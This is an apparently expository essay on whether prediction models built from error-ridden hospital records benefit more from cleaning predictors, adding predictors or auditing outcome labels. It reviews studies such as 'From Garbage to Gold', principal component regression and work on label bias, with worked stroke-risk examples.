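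More training cases can make up for wrong labels if the right class is still the most common label, but they can't make up for a noisy blood-pressure reading, because the new patient's reading is noisy too.

### Evidence for correcting anyway

Two studies found that accounting for measurement error improved predictions from noisy predictors. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, report a substantial improvement over learning the relation between W and Y directly. Their method avoids the mistake in the example above, which was to apply the slope for X to W. It assumes that the researcher knows the form of the relation between X and Y, and uses that form to limit how Y can depend on W, so the model has less to learn from the data. If the assumed form is right, this should help most when data is scarce.

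Brown and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the theory. They simulated 80 cases with 100 predictors, only ten of which affected the outcome, each with a slope of 1. They compared three methods. The lasso, a form of regression that sets many slopes to zero, ignored the measurement error. CoCoLasso, a version of the lasso, corrected for it, as did their own method, MEBoost, which builds up the slopes in many small steps. The table gives the mean squared errors in their basic scenario, averaged over 1,000 simulations.

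| Method | Predicting from true values | Predicting from recorded values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEBoost | 4.86 | 10.65 |
| Lasso | 7.13 | 11.63 |
| CoCoLasso | 6.30 | 12.53 |

When predicting from recorded values, MEBoost beat the ordinary lasso in nine of ten scenarios. However, the set-up of the basic scenario means that no method using those values could get an error below 8.49, and the true slopes of 1 would give 9.75. Even a perfect correction would therefore predict worse than the right flattened slopes, as the theory implies. Both MEBoost and the lasso had errors above 8.49 because 80 cases are too few to pick out the ten useful predictors and estimate their slopes well. The small sample hurt MEBoost's predictions less, so its advantage over the lasso should disappear with enough data.

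Brown and colleagues think the advantage came from an extra setting in MEBoost rather than the correction. At each step, the method changes every slope whose signal exceeds a threshold, which is chosen by cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the training data). Since these slopes all change by the same amount, the method probably suits a simulation in which the ten useful predictors have equal slopes. Testing the same stepwise method without the correction would have settled the question, but they did not do this.

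Brown and colleagues' other results also suggest that the correction mattered less than the threshold. CoCoLasso corrects for measurement error too, but it did worse than the ordinary lasso on recorded values in all ten scenarios. MEBoost did slightly better, with an error of 10.21, when given twice the true error variance. Brown and colleagues also applied MEBoost to a diet study with 219 participants. With a middle threshold, its error on held-out participants was between 5.6 and 6.0 for all three amounts of measurement error they assumed, compared with 7.9 for the lasso. With a low threshold, its error was above 22.

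### Filling in missing values

Imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates, is an especially well-tested way of repairing predictors. In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) took 19 datasets with numerical outcomes and deleted predictor values completely at random, each with a probability of 20% or 50%. Such gaps are the easiest to fill well, so the experiment should show imputation at its most useful.

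They filled the gaps in four ways. The simplest replaced each missing value with the column's average. Two others predicted each predictor from the rest, one with linear regression and one with random forests, and the fourth treated the predictors as jointly normal. They then trained a basic neural network, a more elaborate network called SAINT, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They ran every combination with and without a missingness indicator, an extra yes-or-no column for each predictor that shows which values were missing.

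Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that better imputation improved predictions only a little. Raising the R² (the share of variance explained) of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model, the gain was at most about 0.0025. With half the values missing, the best and worst imputation methods differed in R² by about 0.3, so switching from the worst to the best would raise the R² of XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

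The basic network gained the most, and without the indicator it was the only model with a statistically significant gain. Adding the indicator made good imputation less important. On a bike rental dataset with half the values missing, a gain of 0.1 in imputation accuracy raised the basic network's R² by 0.023 without the indicator but made almost no difference with it. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made a value's chance of being missing depend on its size, as often happens in real data, better imputation helped even less.

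Despite these results, the missing values could still have been useful. An imputation method estimates a patient's blood pressure from her other recorded predictors, which a flexible model can use directly, so it adds no new information about her. Measuring her blood pressure would add information. In the experiments, the models relied less on a predictor when its values were imputed than when they were observed.

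### Errors that nobody can see

Undetected errors in a predictor can increase prediction error more than missing values do, because nothing marks which values are wrong. In the earlier example, where Y = X and X has a variance of 1, suppose half the values of X are missing at random and the rest are exact. The model predicts perfectly for half the patients and uses the average for the others, so its mean squared error is 0.5. If the missing values are instead silently replaced with those of randomly chosen other patients, the model has to give every value less weight. The best slope is then 0.5, and the mean squared error rises to 0.75.

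Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments also suggest that it helps to know which values to distrust. The missingness indicator improved predictions even though the deletions were random and so carried no information about the outcome. A shuffled indicator, which showed how many of a case's values were missing but not which ones, made the neural networks perform worse and left XGBoost's performance unchanged. With half the values missing and no indicator, XGBoost did best when it handled the gaps itself, because filling them in beforehand hid which values were real.

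Many of the errors in the Abu Dhabi records can't be seen in the data, because a patient with unrecorded diabetes gets the same 0 as a patient without it. The results on missing values therefore probably overstate how well a model would cope with these errors. The hospital could make some of them visible by recording whether each patient has ever had a blood-sugar test, so that the model can distinguish patients who tested negative from those never tested.

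## Can many imperfect predictors make up for one another's errors?

The examples in the last section had one or a few badly measured predictors. A hospital record contains thousands of predictors, and many reflect the same underlying condition. A patient with narrowed arteries may have both a high cholesterol result and a code for chest pain, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the other.

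### Averaging

Suppose several predictors are proxies for one hidden cause, so that each recorded value equals the cause plus an error. Reliability here means the share of a proxy's variance that comes from the hidden cause. If the cause and the error each have a variance of 1, one proxy has a reliability of 0.5. As with repeated readings, averaging k proxies with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1/k. The reliability of the average is

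1 / (1 + 1/k) = k / (k + 1)

This is 0.8 for four proxies and 0.9 for nine. Psychologists use the same rule, the Spearman–Brown formula, to work out how many questions a test needs.

Averaging proxies doesn't cancel the errors they share. If the true value and each proxy's error both have variance 1, and a quarter of each proxy's error variance comes from one common source, the average of k proxies has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.75/k. Its reliability is 0.70 with four proxies and 0.75 with nine, and it stays below 0.8 however many proxies the hospital adds.

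An error shared by the proxies also makes them seem more reliable than they are, because it raises the correlation between any two of them from 0.5 to 0.625. Someone who attributed all of that correlation to the hidden cause would calculate a reliability of 0.94 for the average of nine proxies, when the true value is 0.75.

Pooling also works for yes-or-no entries. In the earlier diabetes example, 300 of the 8,300 patients without a diabetes code had the disease, but the model gave all 8,300 a stroke risk of 1.07%. Suppose 60% of those 300 patients and 2% of the other 8,000 have a recorded prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. Of the 340 patients with a prescription, 53% have diabetes. If, among these 340, 70% of the patients with diabetes and 5% of the others also have a high blood-sugar result, 134 patients have both entries, and 94% of them have diabetes. A model can then predict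 a risk of 2.9% for these 134 patients, close to the true 3% for patients with diabetes, even though nobody has corrected the diabetes code.

This calculation assumes that the entries go missing independently. If the 300 patients lack a code because another clinic treats them, their prescriptions and blood tests are probably missing too.

### Cleaning predictors or adding more

A proxy can be a poor guide to the hidden cause even when staff record it perfectly. For example, some people with high cholesterol have healthy arteries. Suppose half of each proxy's error variance comes from recording mistakes and half from real differences between the proxy and the cause. Cleaning the records then removes only the recording mistakes. The table gives the reliability of the average if all the errors are independent.

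| Number of predictors | As recorded | After perfect cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

Cleaning four predictors helps as much as adding four uncleaned ones. If recording mistakes made up 90% of the error variance, it would take 40 uncleaned predictors to match four cleaned ones. So which option is cheaper depends on how much of the error comes from recording mistakes. But cleaning four predictors can raise the reliability only to a fixed limit, while adding enough predictors with independent errors can bring it as close to 1 as the hospital likes.

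### The theory of *From Garbage to Gold*

In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John and colleagues turn this difference into a general theory. They assume that a few hidden yes-or-no states, such as heart dysfunction or inflammation throughout the body, cause both the outcome and the true predictors X. Each combination of states, called a configuration, sets a fixed probability for the outcome and for every predictor. For example, inflammation makes a high level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker, more likely. The record contains W instead of X.

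Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty here, and it is zero when the data determine the answer. Measuring a fixed set of predictors repeatedly eventually reveals X, but the set's structural uncertainty remains if X doesn't determine the hidden configuration. Adding distinct predictors reduces both the uncertainty from measurement error and the structural uncertainty, and in the limit of infinitely many predictors the data reveal the configuration. Even then, the outcome remains uncertain because the configuration determines only the probability of stroke.

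For example, suppose half the patients have a hidden state, and each predictor is truly present in 75% of patients with the state and 25% of those without it. If staff record 90% of values correctly, each predictor is recorded as present in 70% of patients with the state and 30% of those without it. A majority vote of nine cleaned predictors is right about the state for 95% of patients, while a vote of nine uncleaned ones is right for 90%. Using 15 uncleaned predictors raises accuracy to 95%, and using 101 raises it above 99.99%.

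The theory gives an upper bound on the chance of error that shrinks exponentially as predictors are added. How fast it shrinks depends on the two configurations hardest to tell apart. If two forms of heart disease cause the same inflammation, ten more signs of inflammation won't separate them. Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some predictors that respond to the hidden states in new ways, and others that repeat existing information but have errors of their own, since an exact copy of an existing predictor adds nothing.

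These results depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in a hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Given the hidden causes, the predictors contain no further information about the outcome | A drug directly prevents strokes |
| There are few hidden causes and many predictors | Strokes have many unrelated causes |
| Given the hidden causes, the true predictors are independent | A diabetes diagnosis leads a doctor to order an eye examination |
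| Recording errors are independent | A faulty machine spoils several results at once |
| Every link involves some chance, but the hidden causes still affect the outcome and the recorded predictors still carry information about them | A code is so unreliable that it is no better than a coin toss |
| Any two configurations differ in their effects on the predictors, and further predictors keep adding to the difference | A weak blood vessel causes no recorded symptoms |
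| There are enough patients | Few patients have a certain combination of causes |
| The model can use interactions between predictors | The hospital uses a simple additive score |

The first and sixth assumptions explain why a single important predictor may still need cleaning. If a rare gene variant raises the risk of stroke and affects nothing else in the record, no number of other predictors can make up for an error in the gene test.

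### Patients and interactions

Even with more predictors, and even if the record reveals every configuration, the model still needs enough patients to learn the risk of stroke in each one. Lee-St. John and colleagues suggest about 1,537 patients per configuration, which is enough to estimate a 50% risk to within 2.5 percentage points. For a risk near 1.4%, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

The Abu Dhabi hospital would have that many patients for any configuration shared by at least 0.28% of its 558,105 patients. But ten yes-or-no causes can produce 1,024 configurations, which average about 0.1% of patients each. The requirement is less strict if each cause affects the risk in a consistent direction, because a model can then learn the cause's effect from common configurations and apply it to rare ones.

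The effect of one predictor depends on the others, so interactions matter. Suppose that, of ten predictors of the 70%-and-30% kind, five are present and five are absent, so the hidden state has a probability of 50%. Changing one predictor from absent to present raises the probability to 84%. If nine of the ten are present, changing the last one raises it only from 99.89% to 99.98%.

Lee-St. John and colleagues show that the best prediction from binary predictors generally has this form, but they go too far in concluding that a model without interactions falls short even with infinite data. Such a model can give everyone the right risk when there is one hidden state and unlimited predictors of this kind. Patients with the state then have 70% of the predictors and the others have 30%, so a straight line relating the share of predictors present to the risk fits both groups exactly. Interactions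 can still matter when there are few predictors, or when two hidden causes together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Errors with a common source

The theory also covers some errors with a common source. Suppose some practices assign codes generously and others strictly, and the record doesn't show which practice entered which codes. If this affects only a limited number of predictors, the rest can still reveal the hidden causes. If the number of affected predictors keeps growing as predictors are added, the uncertainty about the coding style remains, and so does an equal amount of uncertainty about the hidden causes. A healthy patient at a generous practice can look like a sick patient at a strict one, and more codes from the same practice may not separate them.

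The possible loss is largest when patients are split evenly between the two coding styles, at one bit (the uncertainty of a coin toss). It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% of patients fall under one style. Lee-St. John and colleagues recommend collecting predictors from varied sources, such as 100 sensors from ten manufacturers instead of one, and giving the model information about each measurement's source.

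In this analysis, the common source changes the error rates, but individual mistakes remain independent once the source is known. The theory does not explicitly model mistakes that occur together for other reasons. Lee-St. John and colleagues suggest that a flexible model could treat such dependence as an extra hidden state. They prove that if one predictor causes another, as when a diabetes diagnosis leads to an eye examination, adding a hidden state can reproduce exactly the same data while restoring independence.

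However, a record with thousands of such links may need thousands of extra states, which conflicts with the assumption of few hidden causes. Lee-St. John and colleagues acknowledge that it is largely unknown when this would work. The predictors alone also can't show whether a learned state is a disease or a coding habit, which matters most when the same habit affects the outcome labels.

### A simulation with a small clean rival

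Lee-St. John and colleagues tested the main claim on simulated data in which all recording errors were independent. Four hidden states produced the outcome and half of the 4,000 candidate predictors, and the other half were noise. The informative predictors were fairly weak, since each had a 25% to 75% chance of being present under any configuration of the hidden states. About 10% of the recorded predictor values were wrong. In each of 20 repetitions, the team trained random forests on 12,000 cases and tested them on 3,000 others.

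The simulation had two versions. In one, the hidden states mostly shifted each predictor in a consistent direction. In the other, each configuration of hidden states gave each predictor an arbitrary probability, so nothing learned about one configuration applied to another.

The team compared the error-prone sets with a small set of predictors that had no recording errors. The size of this clean set was roughly twice the effective number of configurations, a count that gives rare configurations less weight. Four yes-or-no states have at most 16 configurations, so the clean set had at most 32 predictors. The team chose them with MRMR, a standard method that selects predictors that are related to the outcome but overlap little with one another. The error-prone sets had up to 1,500 predictors.

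In both versions, all the error-prone sets eventually predicted better than the clean one, even when the team picked the predictors at random. Methods that used the outcome to choose predictors improved fastest. With MRMR on the error-prone data, improvement began to level off after about 190 predictors, because MRMR penalizes overlap and so chose pure noise over useful predictors similar to ones it already had. A method that ignored the outcome improved more slowly at first but nearly caught up.

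The clean set was at a severe disadvantage because it was so small. With 10% of values wrong, a hidden state changes a recorded predictor's probability 0.8 times as much as it changes the true predictor's. A weak predictor therefore keeps about 0.8², or 64%, of its information. A random selection of 1,500 candidates includes about 750 informative ones, which together carry about as much information as 480 clean predictors. MRMR chose the clean set from all 4,000 candidates, so its members were better than average, but each would have to carry as much information as about 15 average ones to make up the difference. By the same rough count, the 1,500 random candidates would match only 30 average clean predictors if about 40% of the recorded values were wrong.

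The comparison is reasonable if hand cleaning limits a team to a few dozen predictors. Lee-St. John and colleagues have this practical choice in mind, and they agree that a large clean set would be best. But a hospital with 1,500 predictors can clean 32 of them and keep the other 1,468 as they are. The simulation included neither this option nor a fully cleaned set of 1,500, which would have shown how much recording errors still worsen predictions in a large set.

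The limits on the predictors' probabilities also make cleaning less useful than it might be in practice. Real records can contain a few strong predictors, and correcting one of those could help more than adding many weak ones.

### What the hospital study can show

The theory began as an attempt to explain why the Abu Dhabi model worked. In the 2024 study, Lee-St. John and colleagues tested successive versions of the model over 66 months, covering about 3.4 million patient-months. The AUROC ranged from 0.830 to 0.909 and tended to improve over time. The odds ratio, which compares how common events are in two groups, ranged from 15.3 to 48.1 for the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk and from 7.2 to 45.0 for the next 100.

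These results show that a model can rank patients well using thousands of uncleaned predictors, but they don't measure how much the errors reduced its performance. That would require a comparison with cleaned values of the same predictors. A model with an AUROC of 0.87 might have reached 0.88 or 0.92 with better data.

*From Garbage to Gold* describes the hospital model's performance as significantly higher than expected from the traditional risk model used as the standard of care. But the hospital's model also learned from local patients, whereas traditional calculators had been designed for Western populations. It also used a neural network and adapted as new data arrived. Any of these differences could explain an advantage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using many predictors. The study can't independently confirm the theory, since the researchers developed the theory to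 explain the study's results. Two of the theory's three authors also have a pending patent application on methods for applying it.

### Principal component regression

Agarwal, Shah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler model in *On Robustness of Principal Component Regression* (2019). Principal component regression first finds a few weighted combinations of the predictors, called principal components, that capture most of their variation. It then fits an ordinary linear regression using only those components. The method replaces any missing values with zeros and scales up the others to compensate.

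Dropping the weak components removes noise because a common cause concentrates variation in a few components, while independent errors spread it over all of them. Suppose one hidden cause affects 1,000 predictors measured in 1,000 patients, and the cause and the errors each have a variance of 1. A component's strength is its singular value, the square root of the sum of squares it accounts for. The cause produces a component with a strength of about √(1,000 × 1,000), or 1,000, while the errors alone produce components no stronger than about 2√1,000, or 63. Keeping only the first component removes about 99.8% of the error variance.

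This approach doesn't require knowing how large the errors are or what distribution they follow, whereas earlier corrections for regressions with many predictors, such as the CoCoLasso method in the last section, need information about the errors.

Agarwal and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the method's predictions and the predictions that the true linear relation would give with error-free predictors. For the cases with known outcomes, their bound is proportional to

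r / (ρ⁴ × min(n, p))

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for any departure from a linear relation. Here n is the number of cases with known outcomes, p is the number of predictors, ρ is the share of values that aren't missing, and r is the rank of the true predictors, which is the number of separate patterns needed to describe them. If half the values are missing, the bound is 16 times as large.

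When there are at least as many predictors as cases, the rate without missing values is r/n, the same as for regression on error-free predictors. When there are fewer predictors, adding more of them improves this bound, but adding cases no longer does. Other measurements of a new patient can make up for errors in that patient's data in a way that data from more patients can't.

The bound for all cases, including those with unknown outcomes, has an extra term proportional to k^(5/2)/√n, where k is the number of components kept and n is the number of cases with known outcomes. Halving this term requires four times as many cases with known outcomes. The result also assumes the method uses the new cases' predictors when it calculates the components, so a hospital would have to recalculate the components as new patients arrived.

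The guarantee requires the true predictors to have low rank, at least approximately, and the main patterns to have similar strength. In the example above, a hidden cause with a variance of 1 that affected only one of the 1,000 predictors would produce a component with a strength of about 32, which is weaker than the strongest noise. Dropping the weak components could therefore remove this cause along with the errors. A cause that affected ten predictors would produce a component with a strength of 100 and would stand out from the noise.

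An error common to all the predictors would also stand out, so the method would keep it. In the earlier example, a quarter of the error variance was common to every proxy. This shared error would combine with the hidden cause in a single component, and the reliability still couldn't exceed 0.8.

### Choosing components by their use for prediction

Principal component regression chooses components without using the outcome, so it can discard a weak one that matters for prediction. *Rank-Based Sparse Regression in Principal Components Space under Measurement Error* (Feng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) extends a method by Song and Zou that considers all the components and uses a lasso penalty to select the useful ones. The extension uses a loss function based on the ranks of the prediction errors, so that a few extreme outcomes have less influence.

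The bound includes a separate term for errors in the predictors. If one hidden cause affects all p predictors about equally, this term is roughly proportional to 1/p, as in the averaging example. The term also depends on the eigengap, the difference in squared strength between a useful component and the nearest other component. When the gap is small, errors can easily mix the two components. Halving the gap quadruples the term.

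In simulations by Feng and colleagues, predictions from error-prone data improved as the number of predictors grew, whether the errors were independent or correlated. But the correlated errors still largely cancelled over a large set, because their correlation was 0.5 between neighbouring predictors and halved with each further place. An error common to every predictor would not have cancelled.

They also used 300 measurements of gene activity to predict the activity of another gene in 120 rats, and added increasing amounts of random error to the predictors. The table shows the mean squared error for rats left out of the fitting. Predicting the average activity for every rat would give an error of about 0.021.

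| Added error, relative to the predictors' typical standard deviation | Lasso on the predictors | Song and Zou's method | Rank-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0068 | 0.0098 | 0.0117 |
| 10% | 0.0068 | 0.0082 | 0.0070 |
| 20% | 0.0083 | 0.0095 | 0.0069 |
| 30% | 0.0080 | 0.0081 | 0.0068 |
| 40% | 0.0109 | 0.0098 | 0.0069 |
| 50% | 0.0089 | 0.0098 | 0.0074 |

The ordinary lasso did best with little or no added error, and the rank-based method did best with 20% or more, but every difference between methods was less than twice its standard error. The rank-based method also improved sharply when the researchers added a small amount of error, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the results. The researchers had chosen the 300 predictors for their correlation with the outcome across all 120 rats, including the ones they later left out, so all three methods would probably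 do worse on new rats.

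## When is cleaning the labels enough?

Pooling predictors can reveal a patient's hidden condition, but the model still has to learn from recorded outcomes how much risk that condition carries. If those outcomes are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the wrong risk. In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore advise teams to focus their cleaning effort on the outcome label and leave the predictors as they are, an approach they call "Dirty Inputs, Clean Targets".

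### Random and systematic errors in the outcome

Errors in the outcome count as random here if they are unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome and to any error that affects the predictors. With many predictors, a flexible model can fit random errors without much harm, as in benign overfitting. Lee-St. John and colleagues suggest that a team whose labels contain only random errors can add predictors instead of cleaning the labels.

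Systematic errors follow patterns in the predictors. The model can't distinguish a coding habit from a disease, so it learns the error as if it were real signal. The paper calls this malignant overfitting. Cleaning the label removes the link between the coding habit and the outcome.

For example, suppose patients at two clinics have the same true risk of stroke, 10%, but clinic A records 90% of strokes and clinic B records 50%. A model that includes clinic as a predictor will estimate a risk of 9% for A and 5% for B. If auditors find every missed stroke, a model trained on the corrected labels will estimate 10% for both.

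Without an audit, the hospital would do better to leave the clinic out of the model's inputs. The model would then predict 7% for everyone, which is 3 percentage points too low. With the clinic included, its predictions are off by 1 point in A and 5 points in B. The root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, is 3.6 points with the clinic and 3 points without it.

But a model may be able to infer the clinic from the other predictors. Suppose 100 conditions unrelated to stroke each affect 20% of patients, independently of one another, and clinic A records 90% of cases while clinic B records half. The average patient then has 18 of these codes at A and 10 at B, and the number of codes alone is enough to identify a patient's clinic about 88% of the time. If a model included all 100 codes, its predictions would move most of the way back to 9% and 5%.

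*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The paper compares two models trained on the recorded outcome Y', one of which has an extra predictor Z. Suppose that, among cases that are alike on all the other predictors, the predictions made with Z are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true outcome Y. Then adding Z can't reduce the mean squared error for Y, and it increases it if Z changes the predictions at all. In the example, Z is the clinic, which has no relation to true risk.

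They also prove that adding predictors generally does help if Y' is Y plus an error that is independent of the predictors. This supports the division into random and systematic errors, but errors in a yes-or-no label are rarely independent of the predictors. Suppose both clinics record 70% of strokes and miss the rest by chance. A patient with a true risk of 10% then has a recorded risk of 7%, and a patient with a true risk of 30% has a recorded risk of 21%. The recorded risk is 3 percentage points too low for the first patient and 9 points too low for the second. A clinic can only miss a stroke in someone who had one, so the size of this shortfall depends on the causes of stroke.

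More predictors would still improve the ranking in that case, but no number of them would raise the 7% back to 10%. If the hospital needs accurate probabilities, it has to check some labels even when the errors are random.

### When one source corrupts both sides

Shared error can do more than shrink a clinic's predicted risks. Suppose 20% of the patients at each clinic have diabetes and a 30% risk of stroke, while the others have a 5% risk, so the average is still 10%. Clinic A records 90% of diabetes cases and 90% of strokes. Clinic B records half of each. Within a clinic, whether staff miss a patient's stroke doesn't depend on whether they missed her diabetes. With unlimited data, a model that knows the clinic would predict these risks:

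| Patient | Trained on recorded labels | Trained on audited labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A, diabetes code | 27% | 30% |
| Clinic B, diabetes code | 15% | 30% |
| Clinic A, no diabetes code | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Clinic B, no diabetes code | 3.9% | 7.8% |

Among patients without a diabetes code, those at clinic B are at higher risk of stroke because more of them have unrecorded diabetes. The model trained on recorded labels ranks them lower because clinic B also misses more of their strokes. Auditing the strokes corrects this order without changing any diabetes codes. The clinic remains a useful predictor after the audit because a missing code is weaker evidence that a patient doesn't have diabetes at clinic B than at clinic A.

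Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same reversal in criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one living in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to produce the same record. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again, in which case a model trained on arrests ranks the two people in the wrong order.

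One study used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the study simulated future offences under different assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood to a model of age and past arrests improved its ranking of true reoffending under some assumptions and worsened it under others. The arrest records alone can't show which assumption is right.

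Hospital records have a similar problem. Patients who often see doctors have more codes of every kind in their records and are also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. A model could learn that a code for a routine screening test predicts stroke, when the code mostly predicts contact with doctors. The model would then direct medical attention to patients who already get a lot of it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that such errors can undermine the power of machine learning to change health care.

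### Two meanings of "enough"

Clean labels are enough for a flexible model, given enough data, to learn the true risk of patients who share a given record. The model may still predict less well than it would with clean predictors. At clinic B, half the patients with diabetes have no diabetes code. These uncoded patients have a 30% risk, but even the model trained on perfect labels predicts 7.8% for them.

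The table gives the root mean square difference between predicted and true risk, averaged over both clinics. "Corrected" means the hospital has corrected the diabetes codes of new patients as well as those in the training data.

| Stroke labels | Diabetes codes | Error in predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded | As recorded | 7.3 points |
| Audited | As recorded | 5.8 points |
| As recorded | Corrected | 5.1 points |
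| Audited | Corrected | 0 |

In this example, correcting only the diabetes codes helps more than auditing only the strokes. With other numbers it could be the reverse.

Lee-St. John and colleagues reasonably answer that a real record has thousands of predictors, and that prescriptions and blood tests could reveal the unrecorded diabetes. With enough predictors whose errors are independent, the error with audited labels would fall from 5.8 points towards zero without anyone correcting a code. With the recorded labels, the same predictors could only reduce the error from 7.3 points to 5.1, because adding predictors doesn't correct errors in the labels.

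That answer fails if the entries tend to go missing together, and American records give some evidence that they do. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the electronic records of 134,513 people with the conditions they reported in a survey. People who had delayed care or had trouble affording it had significantly more missing diagnoses for 29 of the 37 conditions in the study. Of those in this group who reported hypertension, 47% had no record of it, compared with 41% of everyone else who reported it.

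Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the electronic records to predict who would have type 2 diabetes recorded within two years. At the cut-off they chose, it identified 66% of new cases among people with no access problems, 58% among people with cost problems and 57% among people who had delayed care. Adding the self-reported conditions as predictors raised the figure for people with cost problems from 58% to 69%. Because the labels stayed the same, the improvement suggests that missing information in the predictors had caused much of the gap.

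The result is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. They imply that such percentages were measured to within a point, but only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this part of the study (0.6%) had diabetes recorded, which is too few for that precision. The AUROC also did not differ significantly between the groups.

The labels may also have been wrong, and Zink and colleagues say they could not check them. They excluded people whose records already showed diabetes, but they describe no such rule for people who reported having it. Some cases counted as new may therefore have been existing diabetes that was recorded late, which a person's own report of diabetes would easily predict.

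### "Fully neutralized" and "infinite"

Lee-St. John and colleagues write that, once the label is clean, the risk of malignant overfitting from shared error is "fully neutralized". This is true if every label is right, because the model can't learn an error that the labels no longer contain. A partial audit removes only part of the risk. If reviewers find half the missed strokes at each clinic, the labels include 95% of strokes at A and 75% at B, and the model from the first example learns stroke rates of 9.5% at A and 7.5% at B.

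The statement also covers only the risk that comes through the labels. The coding habits remain in the predictors, and the paper only hypothesises that a flexible model can isolate them.

The paper goes further and calls the marginal return on cleaning the outcome "infinite". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the audit of the two clinics reduced the error from 7.3 points to 5.8, a finite gain at a finite cost. The claim makes more sense as a statement about substitution, since no number of extra predictors can replace the audit.

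How much label cleaning helps also depends on the model. In the relabelling test by Bernhardt and colleagues, an ordinary network gained up to 6.8 points of accuracy, but one first trained on unlabelled images gained only 1.6, from 78.7% to 80.3%. Completely clean labels would have raised its accuracy only to 80.7%. The label errors in this test did not come from a source that also corrupted the images. Gains could be larger where the same source affects both, but they would still vary between problems.

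The simulation in *From Garbage to Gold* can't show how much cleaning the labels helps. As described, it has recording errors in every predictor but none in the outcome, so the models apparently learned only from true outcomes. All the recording errors were independent, so the simulation didn't test shared errors either. Lee-St. John and colleagues acknowledge that their core analysis does not explicitly model errors in the outcome.

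The Abu Dhabi hospital study that inspired the theory didn't use clean outcome labels either. Its model used uncleaned diagnosis codes for both predictors and outcomes, so the results can't show how much cleaning the outcome labels would have helped.

Wrong labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong predictors. One method in the paper repeatedly adds the predictor most closely related to the current model's mistakes. If many of those apparent mistakes are errors in the labels, the method will pick predictors that reflect coding habits. Lee-St. John and colleagues recommend choosing predictors without using the outcome when the labels are unreliable. A hospital that plans to audit its labels should therefore do so before using them to select predictors.

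### Conditions for leaving the predictors dirty

Cleaning only the labels is enough under four conditions. One is that the hospital wants predictions rather than estimates of causal effects. At clinic B, patients with diabetes are six times as likely to have a stroke as patients without it. Even with audited labels, patients with a diabetes code are only about four times as likely to have a stroke as those without a code. The lower ratio is correct for predicting strokes from the codes, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as the effect of diabetes.

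Predictors also have to mean the same thing when the hospital uses the model as they did in training. If clinic B started recording 90% of its diabetes cases, the risk of a patient without a code would fall to 5.6%, but the model would still predict 7.8%.

The predictors must retain enough information for the decision. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, half of clinic B's patients with diabetes go untreated because their predicted risk is 7.8%. The same predictions may be good enough if the hospital only wants to know how many strokes to expect next year, because they are right on average.

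The last condition, and the hardest to meet, is that the audit must use a source that doesn't share the error, so clinic B's own charts may not be enough.

Strokes have an advantage here because, as Philip and Ozkaya point out, we can infer afterwards whether a patient had one, even if the first doctor missed it. They use this to compare doctors' testing decisions with a model's predictions of stroke risk. The hospital could use later records in the same way to correct its labels, although it would have none for patients who never come back.

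For diabetes, a blood test can serve this purpose. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses a US national health survey that includes both reported diagnoses and measured blood sugar. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, and both a simple and a complex regression trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. The paper's own model assumes that uninsured people must have more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. With this correction, its predictions were well calibrated.

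The diagnoses alone could not show how much more severe the symptoms had to be, so that had to come from outside information. But the correction used one threshold for insured people and another for uninsured people, so a hospital may not have to check every label if it can measure how the error differs between groups.

Independent labels are often missing for most patients. MPOG's *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a set of slides on heart attacks, recommends training on the results of a test for blocked arteries instead of on doctors' judgments, but 98% to 99% of patients never had the test. Doctors choose whom to test, so the tested patients may differ from the rest even when their records look the same. A model trained only on tested patients could therefore be wrong about untested ones, even if its labels were perfect.

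### When the outcome is the wrong one

An audit can correct errors in how an outcome was recorded, but it doesn't help when the label measures the wrong outcome. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicts the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient is. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

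Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the bills for errors would not have removed the disparity, because even if every cost in the data were correct, the algorithm would still favour patients who spend more over patients who are sicker.

The remedy is to predict a different outcome. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped relying only on a single prediction such as future cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests using the number of chronic diseases as a measure of need.

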